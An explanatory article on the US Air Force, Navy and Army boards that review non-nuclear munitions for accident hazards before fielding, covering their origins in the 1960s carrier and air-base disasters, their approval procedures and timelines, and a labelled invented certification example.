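# Independent weapon and munitions safety review boards in the US armed services

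## What are the weapon safety boards, and why were they created?

The weapon safety boards of the US armed services are standing panels of engineers, ordnance specialists and officers who examine a weapon's design for accident hazards before troops receive it. The Air Force and the Space Force share the Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board (NNMSB). The Navy and the Marine Corps share the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board (WSESRB). The Army has several boards, including the Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB). The boards originated in the second half of the 1960s in response to a run of accidents in which American munitions killed the crews who handled them. Their record is also relevant to the recent AI policy question of whether someone other than the developer should examine a model for dangers before its release.

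Suppose the Air Force wants to hang a new 500-pound bomb under a fighter. Can a crew carry this bomb safely on this aircraft? The program office develops or buys the bomb, and its head, the program manager, is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. The bomb is a munition, which is any bomb, missile, shell, mine, grenade or other device that carries explosive or propellant. It contains a fuze, the part that keeps the munition safe until launch or release, then arms it and sets it off. Fuzes can be simple. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Was it the Radar?* (2025), an engineer's retelling of a carrier fire, the standard bombs of the Vietnam War had a small spinner that turned for 10 to 15 seconds after release before the bomb was fully armed, which gave the aircraft time to move away.

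The reviewers begin with the ways the bomb could hurt somebody by accident. A condition that could lead to such harm is a hazard: a fuze that vibration might arm on the wing, say, or an explosive filling that would go off in a fuel fire. The event itself, the bomb exploding on the taxiway, is a mishap. Damage to the enemy is neither, since that is what the bomb is for. Designers can remove some hazards outright, and for others they add precautions, such as a pin that the ground crew pull at the last moment. Residual risk is the danger that remains after all this, and with a few hundred pounds of explosive under a wing some always remains. A named official then has to sign for it, a step known as risk acceptance. The ladder of signatures in the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity's *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005), a Navy briefing, runs from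 the program manager, for low and moderate risks, up to an assistant secretary of the Navy for high ones. (A matrix of severity and likelihood sorts the risks into those grades.)

A successful review leads to a safety certification, the formal finding that the design is safe enough for operational use, and then to fielding, the issue of the weapon to operational units. The boards have different roles in this process. The NNMSB makes a recommendation, which the Air Force Chief of Safety, a general, approves or rejects. The Department of the Air Force (2025) allows no new non-nuclear munition into its inventory without safety certification, wherever the munition comes from. The Navy's board states whether it concurs with a design and makes recommendations, and the program manager reports what the program has done or plans to do about them. The Army's fuze board issues certificates in its own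 name. *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, by Janow, the board's chairman in 2011, lists two certificates as mandatory, one before initial production and one before fielding.

An Army fuze certificate covers one configuration in one application, but Janow complained that some contractors and defense officials were telling customers that a certified fuze would pass automatically in a new weapon. The Air Force assesses the munition's hazards separately from the aircraft's. Its board alone decides how probable each hazard in the munition is, regardless of precautions taken at higher levels. For example, if a loading procedure makes an accident on the flight line less likely, the aircraft's engineers may count that in their own estimate for the aircraft, but they may not use it to lower the estimate for the bomb. Since November 2025, every munition before the Air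 Force board has also needed an analysis of accidental warhead detonation.

### The main boards

| Board | Services | Founded | What it reviews | Parent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNMSB | Air Force, Space Force | September 1965 | Non-nuclear bombs, missiles, guns, ammunition and fuzes, with their racks, launchers and test equipment | Air Force Safety Center, which supplies the chair |
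| WSESRB | Navy, Marine Corps | 1967 or 1968 | Weapon and combat systems, including upgrades to old ones | Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, part of Naval Sea Systems Command |
| AFSRB | Army | Late 1960s or 1970 | Fuzes for non-nuclear munitions, and munitions that soldiers place by hand | Army Fuze Management Office, part of the Army's Armaments Center |

Two of the founding dates are uncertain. The Navy's 2005 briefing dates the WSESRB to 1968, while other accounts give 1967, the year of the fire that prompted it. *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026) dates the Army board's official formation to 1970, but Janow, who ran the board, dated it to the late 1960s. Both may be right if a working panel met for a year or two before the Army made it official, though neither source explains the gap.

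The AFSRB has the narrowest scope of the three boards because it judges the fuze and leaves most of the rest of the weapon to others. In 2005 the Army also had an Ignition System Review Board and a Materiel Release Board, which made a final check of a system's safety, supportability and suitability before release. The Army now also has a Weapon Systems Safety Review Board, which is closer to the Navy's board than the AFSRB is. The Navy has a separate panel for fuzes, the Fuze and Initiation Systems Technical Review Panel. Barth counts this panel, the AFSRB and the NNMSB as the military's three fuze safety authorities. All three boards belong to the services whose weapons they review, though Army and Navy officials describe theirs as independent.

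### Three gates that the boards do not keep

A new weapon goes through other reviews before it reaches the troops, and approval in one does not count as approval in another. Military lawyers assess whether the weapon is lawful under the law of war. The Department of the Air Force states that its board's safety analysis does not replace that legal review. Operational testers assess whether the weapon works when its intended users operate it in conditions close to combat. Their work overlaps with that of the safety boards. The Air Force's operational test center has a vote on the NNMSB, and an approaching test is one of the events that bring a program before the Navy's board. Effectiveness and safety remain separate questions, however, because a missile that hits every target on the range can still be dangerous in a ship's magazine.

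The third gate is the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). It applies chiefly to weapons that are both highly autonomous and able to kill. Breaking Defense reported after the directive was revised in 2023 that such a weapon needs one review before formal development begins and another before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of these requirements for urgent military need, and some systems, such as automated defenses against a mass of incoming missiles, are exempt. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, and when campaigners asked again in early 2023, officials declined to discuss particular weapons. The safety boards' work is much more routine, with Army fuze programs coming up for review every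 quarter. A drone that picks its own targets could need both kinds of approval, one for how it selects targets and the other for the explosive it carries.

### The accidents behind the boards

In 1964, before any of the accidents, an assistant secretary of defense asked the services to report on the safety of their non-nuclear armament. Early in 1965 the Air Force concluded that it needed a more disciplined approach to improving the safety features in the design of its conventional weapons. In May 1965, explosions occurred at Bien Hoa, an air base in South Vietnam. The Department of the Air Force, in its brief official history of the board, calls the event a disaster and says it made the problem urgent at national level. That September, Air Force Systems Command set up a Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Group, which became the NNMSB.

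Officials had noticed the gap before Bien Hoa, but they created a standing group only after the disaster there. The command had its own Directorate of Armament Development at Eglin Air Force Base establish and chair the group, so weapons developers ran the first safety board. The Air Force Safety Center now chairs the board, but the system safety office at Eglin, the directorate's successor in this work, still conducts its studies.

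On 26 October 1966, a sailor aboard the Navy carrier USS Oriskany, off Vietnam, accidentally set off a magnesium parachute flare. He panicked and threw it back into the ship's flare locker instead of overboard. The fire killed 44 men and injured 138, and many of the dead were pilots overcome by toxic smoke in their sleep. *H-008-6* (Cox, 2017), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, attributes the ignition to human error. The Oriskany fire is therefore a weaker argument for reviewing weapon designs than the other carrier fire. Still, a flare that can be lit by accident in a locker with some 250 others is a hazard, and better training would have addressed only part of it.

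The fire on USS Forrestal on 29 July 1967 was far worse, killing 134 people and injuring 161, and the Navy investigated it in great detail. The ship was about to launch its second strike of the day against North Vietnam, and more than 20 fuelled and armed aircraft were crowded together at the rear of the flight deck. Shortly after 10:50, the pilot of a Phantom fighter switched from external power to the aircraft's own generators. This sent a surge through the wiring that fired a Zuni, an unguided 5-inch rocket, from its pod under the wing. The rocket crossed the deck and ruptured the fuel tank of a Skyhawk attack aircraft. At least one 1,000-pound bomb fell from the Skyhawk into the burning fuel. It exploded 94 seconds after the fire began and killed almost all of the specialist firefighting team. More bombs exploded, and burning fuel poured through the holes in the deck into the sleeping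 quarters below.

That rocket should not have been able to fire. In Compliance Magazine lists six interlocks between a Phantom's pilot and a Zuni, and the Navy's engineers held that an accidental launch from the deck was impossible with all six in place. The pilot had to select the weapon, turn on a master arming switch and press the trigger. A fourth interlock blocked firing while the landing gear doors were open, as they are on deck. The last two were on the launcher. One was a safety pin, which worked a switch that was supposed to keep any firing signal from the rockets. The other was a plug on a short cable, the "pigtail", which connected the launcher to the aircraft's wiring. Crews were supposed to leave the pin in and the pigtail unplugged until the aircraft was at the catapult, seconds from takeoff.

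Connecting the pigtails at the catapult was slow, however, and a crewman who fumbled the connection delayed the launch. The Navy's investigators found that about four weeks before the fire, two of the ship's committees, which planned and coordinated its weapons, had met to discuss the delays. They agreed that crews could connect the pigtails before the aircraft taxied and leave only the pin to handle at the catapult. A memorandum of 8 July recording the decision went to the ship's operations officer but never reached the captain, John Beling, who had to approve the change. The ordnance crews adopted the new practice at once.

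The pin was the remaining safeguard, but it was also out on the morning of the fire, and accounts differ on how. The official inquiry thought wind had probably caught the pin's warning tag and pulled the pin free, a known problem on carrier decks. According to the second instalment of In Compliance Magazine's account, a weapons loader connected the pigtail and removed the pin together, before the engines started. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* describes early removal as a second shortcut that crews had adopted to save more time. According to that article, different people supervised the pin and the pigtail, and apparently nobody realised that both safeguards were off at once. The pilot, Lieutenant Commander James Bangert, was his squadron's safety officer for armament and disliked connecting the pigtail early. The crew told him it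 was approved, and he climbed into the cockpit believing the pin was still in place.

The other four interlocks could not stop the surge because they all sat between the pilot's controls and the launcher. The surge jumped from the launcher's power line directly to the rocket's firing line, and investigators later reproduced such surges in other Phantoms. Of the six barriers, only the two that slowed launches could have stopped this fault.

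The safety pin might not have prevented the launch even if it had been in place. The inquiry attributed the launch to three components failing together: an electrical disconnect on the wing pylon, the switch under the safety pin, and a device in the launcher meant to short out stray current. It found a design defect in the disconnect and judged the pin poorly designed because it was easy to mistake for a similar one from a missile launcher. James Russell, a retired admiral who reviewed the evidence for the head of the Navy, reported that the switch often shorted out in bench tests whether the pin was in or not. The committees that allowed early connection had relied on a part that did not work reliably. An engineer with no launch schedule to meet could have discovered this in bench tests before the ship sailed.

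The bombs were a second reason to examine weapon design. Those on the Skyhawk were AN-M65A1s, more than ten years old, which the Navy had returned to use because it was dropping modern bombs faster than factories could make them. All Hands, the Navy's magazine, describes some as leaking at the seams. The ship's ordnance officer wanted them thrown overboard. Captain Beling also thought them extremely dangerous, but without them he would have had to cancel a combat mission, and Cox writes that he accepted the risk reluctantly. Their fuzes worked properly, and the bombs that fell to the deck did not explode on impact, but the fire set them off. The firefighters had trained for the newer Mark 83 bomb, which could stay in a fire for about ten minutes before it became dangerous. According to a later analysis that Cox cites, at least nine bombs exploded on the flight deck, and eight of them were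 the old type. Other bombs went through the same fire without detonating, so the accident provided an unusually clear comparison of the two designs.

Rear Admiral Forsyth Massey led the formal investigation into the Forrestal fire, and Admiral Russell led a wider study of safety on all the Navy's carriers. Massey's report ran to about 7,500 pages, with 116 opinions and 62 recommendations, according to *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire*, a naval officer's thesis (Stewart, 2004). Half of the recommendations dealt with damage control, and the fire is still best known for changing the Navy's firefighting. Massey's board found that poor and outdated documentation of ordnance, aircraft equipment and procedures, "evident at all levels of command", contributed to the rocket firing. The board cleared Captain Beling. According to In Compliance Magazine, the report blamed the command that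 had supplied the bombs and the launcher, and called for an overhaul of weapons safety from design to use.

The investigators also recommended an independent review process to make sure that every munition met the explosives safety requirements before it joined the fleet. This led to the WSESRB, which Cox lists among the major changes that the fire brought about. The Navy had its own reasons to want such a board. It carries munitions to sea together with fuel, and, as the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity reminded an industry audience in a 2005 briefing, a crew has nowhere to escape to if something goes wrong. The briefing describes the board's job as independent oversight of each program's safety effort, so that proper design at the start prevents mishaps later in a weapon's life.

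Neither Barth nor Janow mentions a similar disaster that led to the Army's fuze board. The board was created in the same few years, when the services were also writing down their rules for safe fuzes. Janow dates the Navy's first edition of the main fuze design standard to 16 June 1967, six weeks before the Forrestal fire, and the next edition to September 1970.

A design board could have addressed only some of the causes of the Forrestal disaster. Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* lists five underlying problems: flaws in the rocket launcher, time pressure that led to waivers and improvised procedures, procedural changes that the command line did not know about, unstable bombs, and too little firefighting training and equipment. The launcher is squarely a matter for such a board, and so are the bombs, provided the board can keep old stock off a ship as well as new designs.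 But engineers ashore would have had no occasion to see the memorandum of 8 July, which sailors wrote on a ship at war about equipment already in service. The Navy draws much the same lesson for its crews today, that one sailor who skips a procedure can defeat a careful system of controls.

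## How does a munition win approval from the Air Force board?

The NNMSB follows Instruction 91-205, which the Department of the Air Force issued on 30 March 2023. The 38-page instruction is the fullest public account of any of these boards. A memorandum of 13 November 2025 amended it, mainly to add a separate route for urgent needs. The memorandum was to expire after a year or when a new edition of the instruction came out, whichever happened first. No new edition appears to be public, so the memorandum's additions, including the required analysis of accidental warhead detonation, may have expired in November 2026. The rest of the procedure dates from 2023 and does not depend on those additions.

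### What the board reviews

The board reviews live bombs and missiles, as well as training versions, guidance units, rocket motors, flares and the equipment crews use to handle munitions. Even a commercial electrical tester needs review if crews use it on an arming or firing circuit. This precaution is reasonable, since a stray electrical surge fired the rocket on the Forrestal.

Nuclear weapons and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, go through separate reviews. The board also does not review the explosives in ejection seats, ordinary trucks and forklifts, tests that contractors run with their own facilities and staff, or joint weapons that the Air Force will neither use nor carry. Surveillance drones that take off from the ground are normally exempt, but the board reviews drones that are built to deliver munitions or need a rocket to get airborne. If a drone carries an explosive charge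 to destroy it when it strays, the board reviews the charge. A board member or the program office can also request a review of an otherwise exempt drone, and the board's executive secretary decides.

The board may study an American munition made only for foreign forces as thoroughly as any other, but in that case its findings are advisory and it does not issue a certificate.

### Members and staff

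Fourteen commands and agencies have one vote each on the board. They include the commands that operate fighters, bombers, transports and special operations aircraft; the regional commands for the Pacific and for Europe and Africa; the training and reserve commands; the Air National Guard; the operational test center; and Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys weapons. The other three votes belong to the Space Force. Duval's *AF Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Approval Process*, a briefing from about 2011, listed 12 members. The number has grown because three Space Force commands replaced Air Force Space Command.

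A voting member is an officer ranked major or above, a civilian of equivalent grade, or a senior enlisted specialist, and serves for at least three years where possible. Members serve as technical experts on munitions and also represent their commands, roles that can conflict. Before each meeting, they circulate the papers within their commands, settle any disagreements there, and bring back a command position. The Chief of Safety appoints the chair, who is a colonel or above, or a civilian equivalent, from the weapons safety division of the Air Force Safety Center.

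The board's executive secretary, who is the technical director of the system safety office at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, does much of the daily work. The executive secretary decides which kind of study a modified munition needs, can send back a study that is not good enough for the board, and certifies simple items without its review.

Duval, who headed the Eglin office, told programs that his engineers carried out their own fault tree analyses (which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it) and presented the results to the board. The program office supplies drawings, test results and analyses, and sends people to the meeting to answer questions. Board members therefore hear about a new bomb mainly from engineers who do not work for its program manager. But these engineers are not fully independent, because they advise the program from its first months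 and so judge a design they helped shape.

Seven of the 14 members make a quorum. A member who cannot attend may transfer their vote to another member if that member and the chair agree. The commands that would use the weapon are supposed to be present, but the chair may proceed if one is missing. For secret programs, the chair picks a special group and sets its quorum, so the normal balance of commands may not apply.

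Nonvoting advisers also attend, including bomb disposal specialists, the office that clears weapons for carriage on particular aircraft, and the executive secretary of the Navy's board. Medical staff must be invited when an item contains depleted uranium, chemical agents or other health hazards. If the members think those present lack the expertise to judge a munition, the chair can postpone the review.

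### Four routes to approval

The complexity of an item and its stage of development determine which route it takes.

| Route | Typical use | Who gives the last approval |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Munitions Safety Study (the full study) | A new bomb, missile or other complex weapon, before operational use | The Chief of Safety, on the board's recommendation |
| Munitions Safety Analysis (the shorter analysis) | Simpler items such as decoy flares, and support equipment | The board |
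| Test Hazards Assessment Review | Flight tests of munitions without a certificate | The board, for the test only |
| Executive secretary's letter | A modified bomb sling, small-arms ammunition, a test of a practice bomb with a small marking charge | The executive secretary, who reports it at the next meeting |

The full study covers the munition from storage to target, describes the hazards and the evidence on each, and ends with the engineers' recommendation. Work on it usually starts once developmental testing is under way, when there is real hardware to describe.

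Programs that use the shorter analysis don't have to go to the Chief of Safety, so they have a reason to call a munition simple. Two rules limit this. Nobody may use the shorter analysis if they expect the certification to raise an issue for senior officials, and the board can demand a full study after seeing the shorter one.

According to Duval, the board must approve a munition before any flight test with a live fuze, warhead or rocket motor. This protects the air and ground crews who handle the munition while its design is still unproven. The board has no authority over tests that do not carry the item on an Air Force aircraft, such as a detonation on a ground range. It also exempts completely inert items that stay attached to the aircraft, and certified munitions flown on an approved aircraft within conditions the board has already accepted. Test projects that use the Air Force Test Center's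 resources also need a separate safety review by the Center before they can fly.

In extraordinary circumstances, the chair may poll members one by one on a flight test instead of calling a meeting. The chair and a quorum must agree to this, and approval must be unanimous rather than by the majority required in a meeting. The stricter rule makes sense, since members polled separately do not hear one another's questions.

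### The calendar

The board holds three scheduled meetings a year, one more than in Duval's day. Each has a fixed countdown in calendar days.

| Days before the meeting | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 90 | The program office delivers final design details, including drawings, electronics diagrams and fault trees |
| 45 | The finished study reaches the executive secretary |
| 30 | The executive secretary announces the meeting |
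| 25 | Members receive the study |
| 14 | Members receive the papers for test reviews and other decisions |
| 5 | Offices with unfinished tasks from earlier meetings report their progress |

Duval asked for data 60 days ahead, so the lead time for programs has grown by half. The 25 days of reading time are a minimum, meant for an agenda of one or two straightforward weapons. The Air Force considers four or five studies of complex weapons ambitious for one meeting, and when a meeting has that many, the executive secretary sends some of them out 45 to 50 days in advance. At three meetings a year, the board can probably review at most about 15 complex weapons annually.

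The executive secretary can ask the Safety Center to waive the 25 days when a delay is significant and unavoidable. Even then, any member can have the item taken off the agenda by stating that their command had too little time. A single command has one of the 14 votes on the munition, but its complaint alone can delay the decision for months.

A program that cannot wait may request an extra meeting. It must pay the members' and chair's travel costs, and the countdown stays the same.

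### The vote, the minutes and the final decision

Members try to reach unanimous agreement. If they fail, they vote openly and the majority decides, with the chair voting only to break a tie. A bare quorum of seven can therefore decide a matter by four votes to three. Members on the losing side may write a minority report, which goes to the Chief of Safety as part of the minutes. Instruction 91-205 contains no figures on how often members disagree or write such reports.

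The minutes record whether each munition is acceptable for further testing or for use. When the board finds a weakness in the design, it can attach conditions, including limits on how units may use the weapon. A member who expects such limits must warn the executive secretary before the meeting so the program can bring in advisers from Air Force or Space Force headquarters.

The board also assigns action items, each to a named office. An item might require a further test or a new warning in a manual. The executive secretary can close an item that is purely administrative or that ends with a definite event, such as the publication of a manual. The board decides whether all other items are complete. Stalled items go into a category called "open inactive" and stay on file until something changes.

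Before the board will recommend a munition for operational use, crews need published instructions for storing, loading, maintaining and disposing of it. The program also needs a certificate that radio and radar transmissions will not set the munition off. The Department of the Air Force's *Hazards of Electromagnetic Radiation to Ordnance (HERO) Certification and Management* (2025) sets the rules for this hazard. Final certification also requires a permanent hazard classification, which determines how people may store and transport the munition.

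Once the members sign the minutes and the chair approves them, the minutes count as an interim certification. Commanders may then "proceed at risk", meaning they can begin operations with the munition while the headquarters decision is pending. For items on the shorter route, the process ends with signed minutes that grant certification. A complex weapon must still go through two more stages.

The Safety Center's weapons safety division first sends the minutes and the study to two headquarters offices, one responsible for buying weapons and the other for munitions logistics. Each has 30 days to agree or object, and silence counts as approval. If an office objects, the division tries to resolve its disagreement with the board. If that fails, the package still goes forward, along with the objection and the reasons for it.

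The package then goes to the Chief of Safety. A separate Department of the Air Force mission directive makes the chief responsible for helping the Secretary of the Air Force and the heads of the Air Force and Space Force run their safety programs. Major General Jeannie Leavitt held the post when the 2023 instruction appeared, and Brigadier General Otis Jones signed the 2025 memorandum. If the chief approves the board's recommendations, they become binding on the offices they name. If the chief rejects a recommendation, the Safety Center tells the commanders concerned, and the interim certification changes or ends. A different official decides whether to accept any residual risk.

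The arrangement favours speed. The headquarters offices have a deadline, but the instruction sets none for the Chief of Safety and no expiry date for an interim certification, so units could in principle operate a munition for a long time with only the board's minutes as approval. But 14 commands have already had the chance to examine the design by then, so the commander is relying on much more than the program manager's assurances.

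The rules on unfinished work are harder to follow. Under one passage, the board cannot recommend operational use until every action it has assigned is closed. Under another, final certification comes when the board acknowledges that all such actions are closed, and Duval told programs that a recommendation for certification might itself produce new ones. The rules most likely mean that a munition can hold an interim certification with some actions still open, and that only final certification requires all of them to be closed.

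### Why another service's approval is not enough

The Air Force does not accept a certificate from the Army, the Navy or a foreign government in place of its own. The instruction does not explicitly say why, but the likely reason is that the board judges a munition under the conditions in which Air Force crews will store, load, carry and fire it, and these differ between services. Navy reviewers, for instance, have to consider storage in a ship's magazine, while Air Force crews may carry the same missile on an aircraft that the Navy does not fly, with different wiring and vibration. Evidence from one setting may therefore be of little use in judging safety in the other.

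The boards can still share the work by holding a joint review, with a chair from each service and one set of minutes for all of them. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) governs reviews of weapons intended for two or more parts of the department. Even at a joint meeting, the Air Force members may withdraw and reach their own position, and Duval told programs that there is no "Joint Board". *Proving Fuze Safety*, an Army briefing (Redington, 2024), describes the same arrangement for fuzes, in which each service keeps its own review and the reviewers meet together when a fuze is for a common munition. A joint program therefore has more people to satisfy, but if one service's engineers miss a flaw, another's may catch it.

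The Air Force has one internal shortcut, for equipment that has passed its separate safety program for nuclear weapons. That equipment also counts as certified for conventional use if the program's reviewers examined its non-nuclear aspects.

### Losing a certificate and regaining it

A certificate has no fixed term. The board reopens a case when the safety features of a munition already in service prove inadequate. The first sign may be a pattern of mishaps, which the Safety Center's weapons safety division must report to the board. The executive secretary and the members concerned then collect the evidence and present it to the full board.

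The largest programs have a standing duty to report to the board on the state of weapons in service, accident investigations, tests of ageing stock and every hazard in the two highest risk grades. Smaller programs have no such duty under the instruction, so the board depends more on someone noticing a problem and raising it.

If the evidence of a fault is serious enough, the board recommends decertification and the executive secretary tells the program office that it urgently needs to correct the fault. The Chief of Safety decides whether to withdraw the certificate, after the same approval steps used to grant one, including the 30 days for the headquarters offices. That is slow for a weapon that might explode by accident, and Instruction 91-205 gives the board no emergency power to suspend a munition on its own. However, the executive secretary's warning can go out sooner, and a commander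 who hears of the danger can stop using the weapon.

If a munition is decertified, the program office has to inform any foreign customers. To regain the certificate, the office must show that it has made the necessary corrections or design changes, and then the munition goes through the original process again.

### An invented example

Suppose a program office is developing a 100-pound glide bomb for fighters, with an electronic fuze that no other weapon uses. The bomb, its program and all the dates are invented, but the deadlines come from the 2023 instruction and the order of the early steps comes from Duval's briefing. In this example, the board meets on 15 March, 15 July and 15 November each year.

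In January of the first year, the program office contacts Eglin, which assigns a safety engineer to the bomb. Because both the bomb and its fuze are new, they need the full study. The engineer and the program office work out which of the board's 33 approved standards and specifications apply. One of these is the main standard for fuze design. According to Redington, it limits a launched munition's fuze to a one-in-a-million chance of arming before launch and a one-in-a-thousand chance of arming before it is a safe distance away.

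The contractor gives the board a first, informational briefing on 15 July, nine months before the first live flight test, which is due the following April. Duval, whose motto for programs was "Come Early, Come Often", advised holding this briefing six to 12 months before the test. One member asks whether the fuze could draw power while the bomb is still on the aircraft. The designers had not ruled it out, so they add a switch that closes only after release. Making the change this early requires only a new drawing, whereas two years later it would have meant opening up finished fuzes.

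The board considers and approves the live flight test at its meeting on 15 March of the second year. The program office delivers its design details by the preceding 15 December, the Eglin engineers finish their test review by 29 January, and the board members receive that review by 1 March.

The test bombs need separate paperwork before they can be shipped to Eglin. Eglin Air Force Base's *Munitions Source Data* (2010), which the base certified as current in 2020, bars shipment until the bomb disposal team has approved procedures for handling the item safely. Staff suspend any new munition that arrives without an approved technical data package. If the package is still missing after 30 days, they arrange to dispose of the munition or return it, and charge the project. A routine review of the package takes at least ten working days. Our program office avoids a suspension by sending the package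 in February.

The flight tests run until the next spring without a safety failure, and the program aims for certification on 15 July of the third year. It delivers the final design details on 16 April. The full study reaches the executive secretary on 31 May and the members on 20 June.

Nine of the eleven members at the meeting vote to recommend certification. The other two write a minority report because they think there were too few tests of the fuze in extreme cold. The majority partly agrees and assigns the program an action item to repeat the cold test on fuzes from the production line. Everyone has signed the minutes by 25 July, and the bomb has its interim certification. A squadron commander can start using it at risk that day.

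The two headquarters offices receive the package on 1 August. The buying office agrees. The logistics office never replies, and on 31 August its silence counts as approval. The Chief of Safety reads the minority report and signs on 20 September. The fuzes pass the cold test in October, the board closes the action item on 15 November, and the certification becomes final 34 months after the first telephone call. By then squadrons could have been using the bomb for almost four months.

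If the fuze supplier instead sent its final electronics diagrams on 7 May of the third year, 21 days late, and the Eglin engineers needed as long as before, the study would reach the members on 11 July, four days before the meeting. A waiver would be unlikely, and even with one, a single unhappy command would be enough to remove the bomb from the agenda. The next scheduled meeting is on 15 November, so the three-week delay would postpone the review by 123 days. The repeat of the cold test would also slip, and the board might not close that item until the following March.

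The program has two ways to limit the delay, though the cheaper one had to start earlier. Duval advised offices to send their data in pieces as they became ready, and the engineers could have finished most of the study while they waited for the fuze. The other way is to pay for an extra meeting. It could be held on 5 August, 90 days after 7 May, which would save 102 days if enough members are free. The program would pay travel costs for the chair and up to 14 members, including those from the Pacific command in Hawaii and the European command in Germany. A program with an idle production line might well find that worth the money, and the members would still have their 25 days to read the study.

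## How do the Navy and Army boards work, and who reviews shared weapons?

The Navy's board meets far more often than the Air Force's. Kratovil (1998), in *Department of the Navy Risk Management Program*, reported that it normally met in the last week of each month and formally reviewed about 55 systems a year. The board settled many more questions by phone, letter or informal meeting. The Air Force can probably review about 15 complex weapons a year, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the Navy's 55 could include items as simple as a detonator. A Navy program that misses a meeting may get another a month later, while the glide bomb in the invented Air Force example had to wait four months.

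### Where the Navy board gets its authority

The office of the Chief of Naval Operations sets the Navy's explosives safety policy in OPNAVINST 8020.14 and, in the same document, orders Naval Sea Systems Command to set up the WSESRB. The command sets out the board's procedures in its own instruction, NAVSEAINST 8020.6.

The current policy is OPNAVINST 8020.14B, a 75-page manual that the U.S. Navy (2022) issued on 18 July 2022. The 1999 edition was also a Marine Corps order and covered both services. The 2022 edition applies to Navy commands and to other organisations on Navy bases, so the Marines presumably use the board under their own orders.

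The procedures are harder to trace. In its 2005 briefing, the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity cites edition D of NAVSEAINST 8020.6 in one place and edition E in another, probably because E was about to replace D. No edition later than E appears to be public. The most detailed public accounts of the board's work are papers and briefings Navy officials gave between 1998 and 2011, and some details have probably changed since.

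The board is still active, and its approval matters even for dummy weapons. In November 2024 the Navy's training command, NETC (2024), required local serial numbers for realistic off-the-shelf training devices that have never held explosives and lack the board's approval.

### The Navy board's members

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity supplies the chair and the secretariat. According to the activity's 2005 briefing, the other members come from:

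- the commands that develop ships, aircraft and Marine Corps equipment
- the fleet
- the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations
- the Naval Safety Center
- the Navy's bomb disposal technical division
- its environmental health center

In 1998 Kratovil listed the bomb disposal and health experts among the specialists who assisted the board, along with experts in software and the disposal of old munitions. The 2005 briefing showed the bomb disposal and health experts as full members. Bomb disposal teams have to deal with weapons that fail to explode, so they have good reason to want a say in the design.

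Members can also influence a program between meetings. The Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)* describes how the center's industrial hygiene staff work directly with a program's safety team and suggest improvements to documents such as the first list of hazards. The board's charter bars anyone responsible for a system's design, production or use from sitting as a member during its review.

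Neither Kratovil nor the 2005 briefing mentions a quorum or a vote, both of which the Air Force sets out in detail.

### When a program comes before the Navy board

The program office has to request a review. Kratovil thought a new weapon would have four "in a perfect world". The first would come early in research and development, while changing the design is still cheap. Others would come before the weapon's first tests aboard ship and before the technical and operational evaluations that lead up to production. Programs that skip or compress these stages should still request a review as early as possible, and always before shipboard testing, when a ship's crew first has the weapon aboard.

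The Navy made part of this schedule compulsory. Under the edition of NAVSEAINST 8020.6 in force in 1998, a weapon needed an appropriate review by the board, though not necessarily a favourable one, before shipboard or aircraft testing and before production approval.

The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity lists more occasions for review. A program may appear before the board ahead of each of the two main engineering design reviews, before developmental and operational tests, and when it moves into production and deployment. An old weapon can return to the board after an upgrade, a mishap, or bad results from quality checks on weapons in stock. A munition like the old bombs on the Forrestal could therefore come before the board long after its design was finished, if someone reported its condition.

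At a formal review, the program's presenter had two hours, including members' questions, while a court reporter recorded the discussion. Two hours is a short time to find the faults in a guided missile, especially when the program office has produced all the data. In the Air Force, by contrast, engineers at Eglin do their own analysis before the board meets.

### What the Navy board's findings look like

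The board states whether it concurs with the design. If designers cannot eliminate a hazard, the program assesses the remaining risk, and the board states whether it concurs with that assessment. The board sends its recommendations to the program manager and the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may enter its next phase. Official minutes record the results.

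Even when the board concurs, an acquisition official still has to sign to accept the risk. In 1998 Navy program managers could do this on their own for "serious" risks, the second-highest grade. By 2005 those risks went to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs and is less directly responsible for the weapon's schedule than the program manager.

According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, the board's tasks include telling fleet operators about residual risks. A sailor who knows that a rocket is sensitive to heat, for example, can keep it away from an engine's exhaust.

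### Why two panels meet before the Navy board

In the late 1980s the WSESRB began creating technical review panels for subjects that needed special expertise. Two meet regularly. The Fuze and Initiation Systems Technical Review Panel examines fuzes and the devices that control the ignition of rocket motors. The Software System Safety Technical Review Panel examines how a program has analysed and tested safety-critical software, along with firmware and devices that behave like software.

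Soto, a member of the fuze panel, gave three reasons for the arrangement at an industry conference in 2011: a panel can review in more depth than the full board, its members are specialists, and its work shortens the board's own review.

The fuze panel spends four to six hours with a program on the fuze or ignition system alone, then discusses it in private for two hours or more. The full board had two hours for the entire weapon. If the board met before the panel, it would either have to judge a missile without knowing whether its fuze was sound or spend most of its time on circuit diagrams that many members could not assess.

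The WSESRB's chair appoints the fuze panel's chair, who picks the members, subject to the board's approval. The members are usually government employees from Navy laboratories. In 2011 the panel had 14 members, six of them from the naval air weapons centre at China Lake, California, where Soto also worked. Members of the Army and Air Force boards may take part.

A program and the panel can deal with each other in several ways:

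- **Formal review.** The program sends its data 21 days ahead and hears the panel's draft findings at the end of the session.
- **Letter data package.** The panel considers a narrow question on a limited set of documents.
- **Technical assistance meeting.** The program discusses a device or an idea with the panel, which issues no findings and keeps no minutes.

The technical assistance meeting helps a designer learn early whether an unusual circuit is likely to cause trouble. It leaves no record, so the program cannot later cite it as approval. To close one of the panel's findings, a program has to justify the closure in a letter package or at a formal review.

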